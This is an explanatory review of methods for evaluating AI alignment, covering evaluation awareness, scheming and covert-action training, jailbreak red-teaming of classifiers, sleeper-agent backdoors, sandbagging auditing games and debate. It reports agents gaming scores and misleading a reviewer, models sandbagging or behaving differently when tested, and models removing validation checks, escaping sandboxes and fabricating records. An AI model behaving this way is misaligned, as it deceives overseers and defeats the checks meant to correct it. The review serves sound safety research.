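Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could invent training methods that reduce known alignment failures. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), power seeking, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes, and received its scores before trying again.

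Three to five tests per failure supplied those scores. On each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each test, which is zero if any of the fractions is zero. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third would therefore score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%. The geometric mean was meant to reward a general change in behaviour instead of skill at one test.

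Chen and colleagues hid one test for each failure from the agents. For all ten failures, the method that ranked first on the visible tests also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. When agents had only one visible test, the gains did not carry over.

The researchers then used the hidden tests to choose which leading methods to examine further, so those tests could no longer give an unbiased estimate for the chosen methods. To get one, they used Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

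The hidden tests are stronger evidence the more they differ from the visible ones. For prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material a model reads, the hidden test switched to agents using tools. For power seeking, it used other games from the same collection, so a method could be fitted to that collection and still pass.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. They had up to eight hours to develop a method, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the agents, unlike the humans, could see their scores and try again, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

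Their check on side effects was rather weak. They rejected a method if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Yet the score for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. With only 200 questions, the check could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so passing it ruled out only larger drops.

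A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as attempts to cheat. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent tried to copy a test's format into its training data, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the model reviewing its proposals. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result, though the researchers note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

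In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agent was using Petri to choose between solutions, so the audit was no longer a held-out test. The 65% is therefore weaker evidence than the audits of the smaller models, even though Opus 4.8 is far more capable than they are.

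### Recognising a test

Held-out tasks guard against a model that has learned one test too well, but they do not help if the model can tell that a new task is also a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an experiment in which nine models read 1,000 transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. All nine models labelled too many transcripts as tests.

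Summerfield and colleagues object to calling this evaluation awareness, because a model that can classify a transcript as a test or real use when asked may never apply that distinction to its own situation. They compare such a model to an image classifier, which can separate indoor scenes from outdoor ones without any information about where its own computer is.

Unprompted remarks in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, are better evidence. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied such remarks in o3. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored, rather than about the task itself. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, and it can be wrong about what the graders want.

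One stage of o3's training rewarded success at tasks and came before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment test runs in which the model's reasoning identified the test as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though the training included no such tests. Metagaming in the broader sense also increased on tests of ability. It rose even where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

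One controlled comparison used two versions of a test. In the first, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would prevent its release, and in the second, that scoring below the same threshold would. Reasoning about evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform, so the increase was tied to the incentive and not merely to the test's appearance.

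Metagaming seems rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures include only metagaming that a model puts in writing. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

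### Did the training work, or did the models notice the test?

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British non-profit that builds tests for scheming, met this difficulty when they tried to train scheming out of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), they measured covert actions as a stand-in for scheming. A model takes a covert action when it deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task.

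The researchers used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to read a written policy and reason about it before acting. edmon02 writes in *When AIs Scheme* that the policy had nine principles, including a ban on covert actions and strategic deception that no appeal to a greater good could override. Training targeted only one type of covert behaviour. The researchers then ran 26 tests that differed from the training material and covered more than 180 environments. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of runs for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

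But the models also more often mentioned that they were being tested. The share of runs in which they did so rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The fall in covert actions might therefore come from better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both.

If the percentages cover the same runs, the awareness that the models wrote down can explain only part of the fall in covert actions. The share of runs in which o3 mentioned a test rose by only 2.2 percentage points after training, while the share with covert actions fell by 12.6 points. Even if every newly aware run would otherwise have involved a covert action, most of that fall would need another explanation. For o4-mini, the extra awareness could explain at most 4.6 points of an 8.4-point fall. These figures don't measure awareness that the models did not write down.

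The researchers also changed the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became less common when the reasoning treated the scenario as a test and more common when it treated the scenario as real. So awareness of being tested affected behaviour, at least when it appeared in the text, but it was not enough to produce good behaviour. During o3's earlier training, awareness had risen tenfold while misaligned actions stayed about as common or became more common in many of the tests.

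On an OpenAI test built from production data, which is closer to real use, edmon02 reports that deception fell by about half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. Covert actions on the constructed tests fell about thirtyfold. Recognition of those tests may explain part of the larger fall, but it could equally be that ordinary deception in chat is harder to train away than the behaviour in the constructed scenarios.

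A model's chain of thought may stop showing whether it is metagaming. In a test that tempts a model to falsify records, Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared a version of o3 from late in its early training with the released version. Metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs in the earlier version to 2.7% in the released one, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned not to write its metagaming down.

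Researchers at Anthropic tried to stop a model from recognising tests by changing its internal activity. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, that were linked to fake or suspicious content and had grown during training. They suppressed these features and ran the tests again. Longterm Wiki, which summarises other people's research, reports that remarks about being tested fell from 80% of runs to between 0% and 40%, depending on the features suppressed, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

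These figures are second-hand, so they should carry less weight than the original measurements. If they are right, the unaltered model's score of zero was too favourable, though most of its good behaviour remained when it was no longer aware of being tested. Experiments of this kind also need a control, because suppressing any feature can make a model behave oddly. The rise has to be compared with the effect of suppressing unrelated features equally strongly.

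### Worse in the test than in use

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) tested six models on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six made the right decision less often in the test than in comparable real situations. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model will behave better when it recognises a test.

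The news site Infobae reports that the gap between test and use ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The real cases came from anonymised Codex records. References to an evaluation appeared in the models' reasoning in 57% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

Success depended on what the model thought the test was for. The test measured whether models respect warnings. They succeeded in 46.1% of runs overall, in 61.3% of runs where they guessed this purpose correctly, and in only 22.8% of runs where they guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection. A warning that appears in the middle of a task looks much like an instruction that an attacker has planted, so a model trying to pass a prompt injection test would ignore the warning it was supposed to respect.

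Those percentages alone do not show that the guess caused the behaviour. Some scenarios may have contained odd-looking warnings that caused both the wrong guess and the failure. Hsu and Arnesen therefore gave the models a stated purpose for the test. Success rose substantially when that purpose was true and fell when it was false. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Hsu and Arnesen conclude that awareness does not necessarily change behaviour, but the models already recognised most of these tests, so telling them may have added little.

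The comparison with real use is less precise than the experiment. According to Infobae, the researchers caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately. Warnings in real work may be clearer, or the right response more obvious, in which case the models would do better there even if they never recognised a test. Six models are also too few to establish a general relationship between metagaming and the size of the gap.

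The finding is compatible with the experiments on covert action, where a model that recognised the test could usually tell easily that honesty was the desired answer. The purpose was easier to mistake in this test. Because recognition can raise or lower a score, developers can't correct for it by subtracting a few points from every result. The spread from 10 to 37 points rules out a single correction even for this test.

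A test may rank models more accurately than it estimates how often they misbehave. OpenAI reports that models with higher scores in the test also tended to do better in production. So the test could still help a developer choose between two versions of a model, even if it gives a poor estimate of how often either would ignore a warning in use.

### Two models with the same results

However realistic the tasks become, there is a formal limit to what they can prove. Let A be a model that behaves as intended on every input. Let B be a model that responds exactly as A does whenever an input carries some sign of a test, and misbehaves on other inputs. If every test input carries that sign, then for any set of results R,

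P(R | A) = P(R | B)

The likelihood ratio is 1 whether the test has 100 tasks or 100 million. This holds even if the model cannot recognise the test, because for any finite list of inputs, one can describe a model that matches A on the whole list and differs from it on some other input.

This is an old problem about evidence in general, since any finite set of observations fits more than one rule. The argument shows that B is possible, but people who accept it can still disagree completely about how likely training is to produce B, which experiments can help to answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic researchers deliberately trained on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. It behaved normally on alignment tests that had nothing to do with grading, and refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it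 would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to misbehave in these ways. This is the reverse of B, since the misbehaviour was reserved for graded tasks, but it shows that training can produce a model whose conduct depends on signs of grading, at least when researchers set out to reward cheating.

The equation also requires B to recognise every test. If it misses each one with probability ε, independently, and misbehaves whenever it does, the likelihood ratio in favour of A after n clean tests is

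1 / (1 − ε)^n

If B fails to recognise one test in 1,000, then 500 clean tests give a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 in favour of A and raise a 50% belief in A to 62%. If it misses one in 100, the same 500 tests give a ratio of about 150 and raise the belief to more than 99%. Making tests ten times harder to recognise therefore has the same effect here as running ten times as many. One way to make them harder to recognise is deployment simulation, which reruns real past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that this method produces rates of evaluation awareness similar to those in production. The ratios above assume that B misbehaves in every test it misses. If it misbehaves in only one of every 100 missed tests, then even with a miss rate of one in 100, the 500 clean tests raise the belief to only about 51%.

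A failed test still rules out A, because A would never have failed it. The argument also doesn't apply to evidence from inside the model, where A and B must differ somehow if they respond differently to the same sign. Testers could tell the two apart by removing the sign from their tasks, but they would first have to identify it, and B's answers to the fixed test don't reveal it.

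## Searches for hidden failures, checked with planted faults

A fixed test gives every model the same questions. An auditor can instead follow up on a strange answer, rephrase a request and, with enough access, examine the model's internal activity. This may reveal failures that nobody thought to write a test for.

If a company claims that nobody can get round its safeguard, one confirmed way round it refutes the claim, however many earlier attempts failed. A search that finds nothing supports the claim only to the extent that the searcher was likely to find a way round if one existed.

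### What an empty search is worth

If 50 of 100 models have a hidden fault, an auditor who detects 90% of faults and never accuses a sound model will find 45 and miss five. Five of the 55 models that pass are then faulty, so a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 50% to 9%. If the auditor detects only 30% of faults, 35 of the 85 models that pass are faulty, or 41%, so a clean result is very weak evidence that a model is sound.

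A weak auditor can make up for this by searching again, if separate searches miss different faults. Seven independent clean results from an auditor that detects 30% of faults bring the chance of a fault down to about 8%. But the auditor may detect 30% because it always finds three kinds of fault in ten and never finds the other seven, in which case searching again adds nothing.

Real auditors also flag some harmless cases, and the share they flag is called the false-alarm rate. If the better auditor also flagged 20% of the sound models, an accusation would raise the chance of a fault from 50% to only 82%. Somebody therefore has to confirm a reported failure, usually by reproducing it, before it can refute a claim. One confirmed failure refutes the claim that the failure never happens, but a claim that it happens in fewer than one in a million conversations could still be true.

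### Paying people to break a safeguard

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers are a good example of a carefully designed search. A classifier is a model trained to sort text, in this case as harmful or harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one classifier reads what the user sends and another reads the main model's answer as it is written and can stop it partway. The researchers generated training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

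A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Many jailbreaks yield only a fragment of forbidden information, but Sharma and colleagues defined a break as a universal jailbreak, which draws out detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. They reasoned that a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need correct help at many separate steps and could not tell a right answer from a wrong one.

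The researchers invited 405 people, some of them experienced red-teamers, through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to find security flaws. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Each participant could win up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions they got the model to answer. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

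No participant got all ten questions answered, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required roughly the same detail as an unguarded model, the best participant got six answered. Participants still obtained some harmful information.

A mistake in the surrounding software caused one apparent universal jailbreak by letting some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers, but concluded that red-teamers should attack the surrounding software too. Excluding the case is fair if the claim is only about the classifiers, but it was a failure if the claim is about the whole system that a user would meet.

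The prizes and the clear target make the null result more impressive, but nobody knows the participants' detection rate. Even if all 405 had made a full attempt, the upper limit on the success rate of similar people would still be about 0.7% by the rule of three. One success can be enough, because whoever finds a universal jailbreak can share it.

The thousands of hours of human effort in this trial also tested prototype classifiers that refused far too many harmless requests, not the more practical version the researchers trained later. The later version raised refusals in real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts of kinds held back from its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

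In February 2025, Anthropic opened a newer version of the system to the public. Within days, some participants had got past every stage of the challenge, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak, which refuted any claim that the newer version had none. The first result is still some evidence that the prototype was hard to break, because the system, the participants and the questions were all different in the second test.

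Anthropic has since changed the design again, so the old searches covered a different system and new ones are needed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) credits contributors with work on two-stage classifiers, classifiers that judge a whole exchange, and probes that read the model's internal activity. HackerOne again supported the human red-teaming. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked various versions.

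### Auditors that are themselves AI systems

People are expensive and get tired, so developers increasingly give the search for hidden failures to an auditing agent, a language model instructed to investigate another model. OpenAI uses such agents alongside fixed tests and observation of its models during training and use. It gives the agents a lot of computing power, and they search for misbehaviour as an adversary would.

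Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the agents found cases of models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that blocked them, trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricating records without telling the user. Each finding, if confirmed, refutes a claim that the model involved never behaves that way.

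None of these audits shows how often a failure happens in real use. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports the same caution from OpenAI, along with the caution that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources. The auditing agents look for situations that bring out misbehaviour, so failures are much more common in an audit than in use. Importance sampling can correct for this with weights, but an agent that makes up its questions as it goes along doesn't supply those weights.

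An audit that finds fewer faults than last year's is also hard to interpret. The new model may be better behaved, or it may be better at evading the agents' methods. To tell which, developers need to know the agents' detection rate on the new model. They can't calculate it from the faults the agents found, because they don't know how many faults there were in total.

### Planting a fault

Researchers can get around this by deliberately training a flaw, called a planted fault, into a model so that they know the right answer. They call the resulting model a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

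In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an early example, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They then put the models through ordinary safety training, including adversarial training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour. The fault survived, most persistently in the largest models, and adversarial training tended to make models better at recognising their real trigger. The models are now old, but the study still shows that safety training can leave a deliberately planted fault in place while hiding it from the people who did the training.

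In that study, the researchers knew what they were looking for. In an auditing game, auditors try to find a fault without being told what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained first to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in its grading, and then to conceal this objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model.

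The game showed that people can find a concealed objective without knowing beforehand what it is, but four teams and a single model are too few to estimate a detection rate. The game also included no harmless models, so it could not measure false alarms.

### The sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added harmless models and made the game much harder. At the UK AI Security Institute, a red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and at most 50% to each harmless one, with evidence that a referee could follow.

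The red team locked the guilty models with a password. A password-locked model does badly on a task unless its input contains a certain signal, so the researchers can prove that it is hiding an ability by supplying the signal. The five models were:

- **Cedar (sandbagging):** a large model that imitated a much smaller one on many kinds of task. Because it copied a real weak model's answers, its mistakes looked natural.
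- **Oak (sandbagging):** a large model that underperformed only on hacking exercises. Its password was a detail of formatting, an indent of two spaces in the list of tools instead of the usual four.
- **Baobab (harmless):** a model that used too many double negatives, a habit that the red team also gave to Oak.
- **Maple (harmless):** a model that sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic as it reasoned.
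- **Yew (harmless):** a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so it seemed to do badly for its size.

In its first 160 person-hours, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train them. It classified only Oak correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three harmless models but at 25% for Cedar, which was sandbagging, and reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

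In the second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers per task. Cedar's scores jumped after training on a single correct answer, and the team raised its estimate for that model from 25% to 96%. It also correctly cleared Maple, though narrowly. But it still wrongly suspected Baobab and Yew, and it lowered its estimate for Oak, the only model it had judged correctly before, to 49%. It therefore judged two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than expected from random guessing.

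The researchers checked afterwards whether the team could have done better. The team had run out of time to train any model on the hacking exercises, or to train Yew at all. That training would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew. Taylor and colleagues warn that success with hindsight is not strong evidence that a blind team would have won, since in a real audit nobody knows which experiment to run in the last hours.

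Training on one correct demonstration of a task restored both sandbagging models' full performance on that task. It also improved some harmless models, so a jump in scores did not prove sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof, and can train the model briefly on the task and measure it again. However, training on other tasks did not work, and Taylor and colleagues think password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

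The final game had only five models and one blue team, too few to calculate a reliable detection rate. But the auditors' failure in one well-run game is enough to refute the claim that auditors can reliably spot sandbagging with these methods in models like these.

### Fifty-six models and a tireless auditor

People who have learned the answer to an auditing game cannot play it again, so testing each new tool requires new auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which let them run the same investigation 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

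The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B. Some show up in ordinary conversation, such as constant flattery. Others are narrow, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations in which an assistant behaved that way, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing a model that did.

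Many of the models confessed when asked directly, which would have made the auditing too easy, so the researchers trained them not to. One method trained the models to copy examples of evasive answers. The other also penalised confessions, and it made the models harder to audit. Combining the fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession produced 56 models.

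The agent investigated each model and then listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. In the results below, a "helper" is a second model that writes many varied inputs for the agent and collects the replies.

| What the agent could use in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from the automated audit Petri | 30.9% |
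| Changes to internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |

Without the helper, the last three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The agent often neglected them. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text, it never did. When it could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

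Some tools made the agent worse by directing it to the wrong problems. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern dramatic opportunities for sabotage. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The changes meant to encourage honesty led models to confess to things they hadn't done, and the agent then investigated these false confessions.

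The averages also combine very different detection rates for different faults. With ordinary chat, the agent found a model's habit of withholding information out of concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. The agent's misses therefore depend heavily on the kind of fault, so repeating the search would help much less than a calculation that assumes independent searches would suggest.

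The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers had planted the fault as on which tool it used. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and copied evasive answers. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received penalties for confessing. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

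Even these percentages overstate the agent's ability in one respect, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent had ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones. In a real audit, someone would have to decide which of the ten suspicions justified delaying a release. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, though, and a more capable investigator might have made better use of the same tools.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, showed that training can make a small auditor much better. They planted behaviours by describing them in a model's standing instructions, then trained Haiku 4.5 to investigate the model. At first they rewarded it for finding concerning conduct, and it learned to fabricate alarming results. When they instead rewarded it for naming the planted behaviour, it learned to state conclusions that its investigation had not established.

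Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and rewarded the better one. Rosu and Wang also found that they had to include models without planted behaviours to keep false alarms from rising. When half the training was devoted to keeping false alarms down, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Its score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6, and its score for realism rose from 4.6 to 14.0, close to Opus 4.6's 13.1. Automated auditors still often produce unrealistic investigations, and a model that recognises one may behave differently.

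### Whether looking inside helped

Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal activity represents. In principle, it should be most useful when a model's words don't reveal a hidden failure, as with Cedar, whose wrong answers closely resembled those of a real weak model.

The blue team in the sandbagging game used probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise deception from a model's internal activity. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model on many tasks, and Taylor and colleagues judged them significantly more effective than reading transcripts. But the red team's double negatives also triggered the probes. The blue team found the readings hard to interpret or check and mostly ignored them, although relying on them would have made its predictions somewhat better.

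The benefit was smaller in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, and it depended on the model. The five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On both groups that had been penalized for confessing, agents with the tools did slightly worse than agents without them.

Their best case for interpretability is a model that was sceptical of AI regulation but of little else. The agent found this scepticism in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, and in eight of 16 when it could use sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into recognisable features. Features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But two of the techniques that used a helper and only the model's text succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

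In another case, a model faked solutions by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoders found relevant features, about the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never worked out what the model was doing.

Interpretability has therefore worked best for raising suspicions that somebody then confirms by questioning the model. If interpretability tools find no fault in a model, none of these experiments supports taking that as proof that it has none. Taylor and colleagues also barred the red team from training its models to defeat the probes, which earlier research had shown to be possible. Probes remain useful evidence only if developers keep them out of training, just as a test loses value once models train on it.

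### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

A detection rate measured on planted faults is useful for a real audit only if it has external validity, meaning that it holds outside the setting where researchers measured it. People disagree about whether it does, and about whether the measured rate is too high or too low for real faults.

Planted faults may be easier to find partly because researchers usually add them in a short burst of narrow training at the end. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a finding by Julian Minder and colleagues that such training changes a small part of the model's internal activity in ways that reveal what the training was about. A fault that built up gradually throughout training might be spread much more widely. The models that learned from documents appear to have the revealing changes that narrow training leaves, which may be why so many tools worked on them and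 so few on the others.

Other planted faults may be harder to find than real ones. The red team trained Cedar directly to do badly, so Cedar never had to reason about whether to sandbag. A model that decided to sandbag on its own might write down its reasons, where a reader could see them. GPT-6 Astra's invented obstacles in safety research, which nobody planted, were much clumsier than Cedar's natural-looking mistakes. But researchers learn only of the unplanted cases they notice, so the known ones are bound to look clumsy.

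Some faults are partly planted and partly natural, such as emergent misalignment after narrow training and the wider misconduct of the Claude model that Anthropic rewarded for cheating. The researchers chose the conditions in these cases, but training produced much of the misconduct without direct examples of it. Such models are probably better stand-ins for real failures than a model taught to praise Anthropic's staff. However, nobody has a complete list of their faults, so an auditor's misses are harder to count.

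The experiments also give some mixed evidence about whether auditing skill carries over from one kind of fault to another. Rosu and Wang's auditor trained only on behaviours written into a model's instructions, yet it improved at finding behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained into the weights. But the tools that helped on the easiest of the 56 models often did harm on the hardest. One detection rate fell from 51% to 22% when the researchers planted the same 14 behaviours differently, so we shouldn't expect it to stay the same for a fault that no researcher planted.

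The most direct evidence on the dispute would come from natural faults that people discovered some other way, for example after a release. Auditors who had never heard of these faults could examine the old model, and researchers could compare their detection rate with the rate on planted faults. Until someone does this on a reasonable scale, planted faults are best used to rule out auditors that miss most of them, since an auditor that finds them all may still miss a real one.

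### Scoring the method instead of the model

Some AI safety researchers have proposed testbed evaluations, which score a safety method, or the team using it, on a problem that resembles the real one but has a known answer. Aerospace engineers similarly test rocket parts in wind tunnels and pressure chambers, because finding a weakness during a launch is expensive. A regulator might require a company to show that its auditors can find planted faults before accepting their report that a new model has no faults.

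Suppose a developer makes 20 copies of a model that is nearly ready for release, plants a different fault in each, and gives them to auditors along with the original. If the auditors find 18 of the 20 faults, their measured detection rate is 90%, but with so few copies the true rate could be as low as about 72% at the 95% confidence level. Suppose also that an evaluator gave the original a 50% chance of having a hidden fault, and the auditors find none in it. The evaluator would lower that chance to 9% if the detection rate is 90%, but only to 22% if it is 72%. Both figures assume that a fault in the original would be about as hard to find as the planted ones. The developer should also include some harmless alterations to measure how often the auditors report faults that aren't there.

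People can also game a testbed. In TrojAI, a benchmark for detecting hidden triggers in neural networks, one successful approach searched for simple patterns. It worked because most of the planted triggers happened to be simple, and it would be of little use against a complicated one. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the faults secret, changing them often and varying everything that isn't needed to make them resemble real faults, including how they are planted. Sheshadri and colleagues give similar advice after finding that results from one group of their models carried over badly to another.

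Testbeds don't have to involve faults. A developer may want to know whether a model trained to be honest on questions people can check will also be honest on questions nobody can check. Researchers can't score answers to the second kind directly, but they can train a model only on answers a ten-year-old could check, then test it on questions that require a doctorate. Experts know the answers to those questions, so researchers can measure how often the model lies.

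## Experiments in which a weaker judge oversees a stronger system

People most need oversight methods when the overseer can't check the answers. But an experiment needs answers that somebody can check, so researchers usually choose an overseer who lacks knowledge or skill that other people have, and use those people's answers to score the result.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching, because the model knows more than one group of people, the non-experts, and less than another, the experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed the design and ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). In the full design, the non-experts try to make the model do a task reliably without the experts' help, and stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then score the result. If it is poor,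 the researchers change the method and repeat the experiment until non-experts succeed on the first attempt. If a future system outperformed every expert, nobody could score the result.

In the simplified version, people chatted with a language model before answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about a story of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. The questions had known answers, so the researchers did not need experts to score the responses.

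| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| A person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did about ten points better than the model alone. If they had done no better, that would have counted against this form of oversight. Participants learned to ask for quotations they could look up in the story, and to restart the conversation and ask about each option separately to see whether the model contradicted itself.

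Unlike real overseers, who would not have this advantage, the participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one person from each group of five for doing better alone than the model did. The design required this, but it made it harder to see cases where the model's help was useless.

The participants were also overconfident. On the exam questions, access to the model raised their average confidence by 26 points and their accuracy by only 18. When the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time, so an overseer like this would confidently approve many wrong answers.

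### Debate and what to compare it with

In plain conversation, the overseer has to think of the right questions. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI system looks for flaws in the first one's answer. The two systems are equally capable and argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, decides which is right. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Debaters can also narrow the dispute, so a judge who can't follow a 50-page proof may still be able to check the single line that one debater says is wrong.

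Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a training method. If true answers tend to win, rewarding a model for winning should teach it to give true answers. Most experiments have skipped the training and measured only whether a debate helps the judge.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Consultancy is meant to mimic ordinary training on human ratings, where a person sees only one side. In many experiments the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that this can make consultancy artificially weak, since a model would not normally argue for an answer it thought was wrong. Debate should therefore also beat a judge who answers alone. If debate beats neither baseline on questions the judge finds hard, the second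 debater adds nothing.

### Hidden text and visible problems

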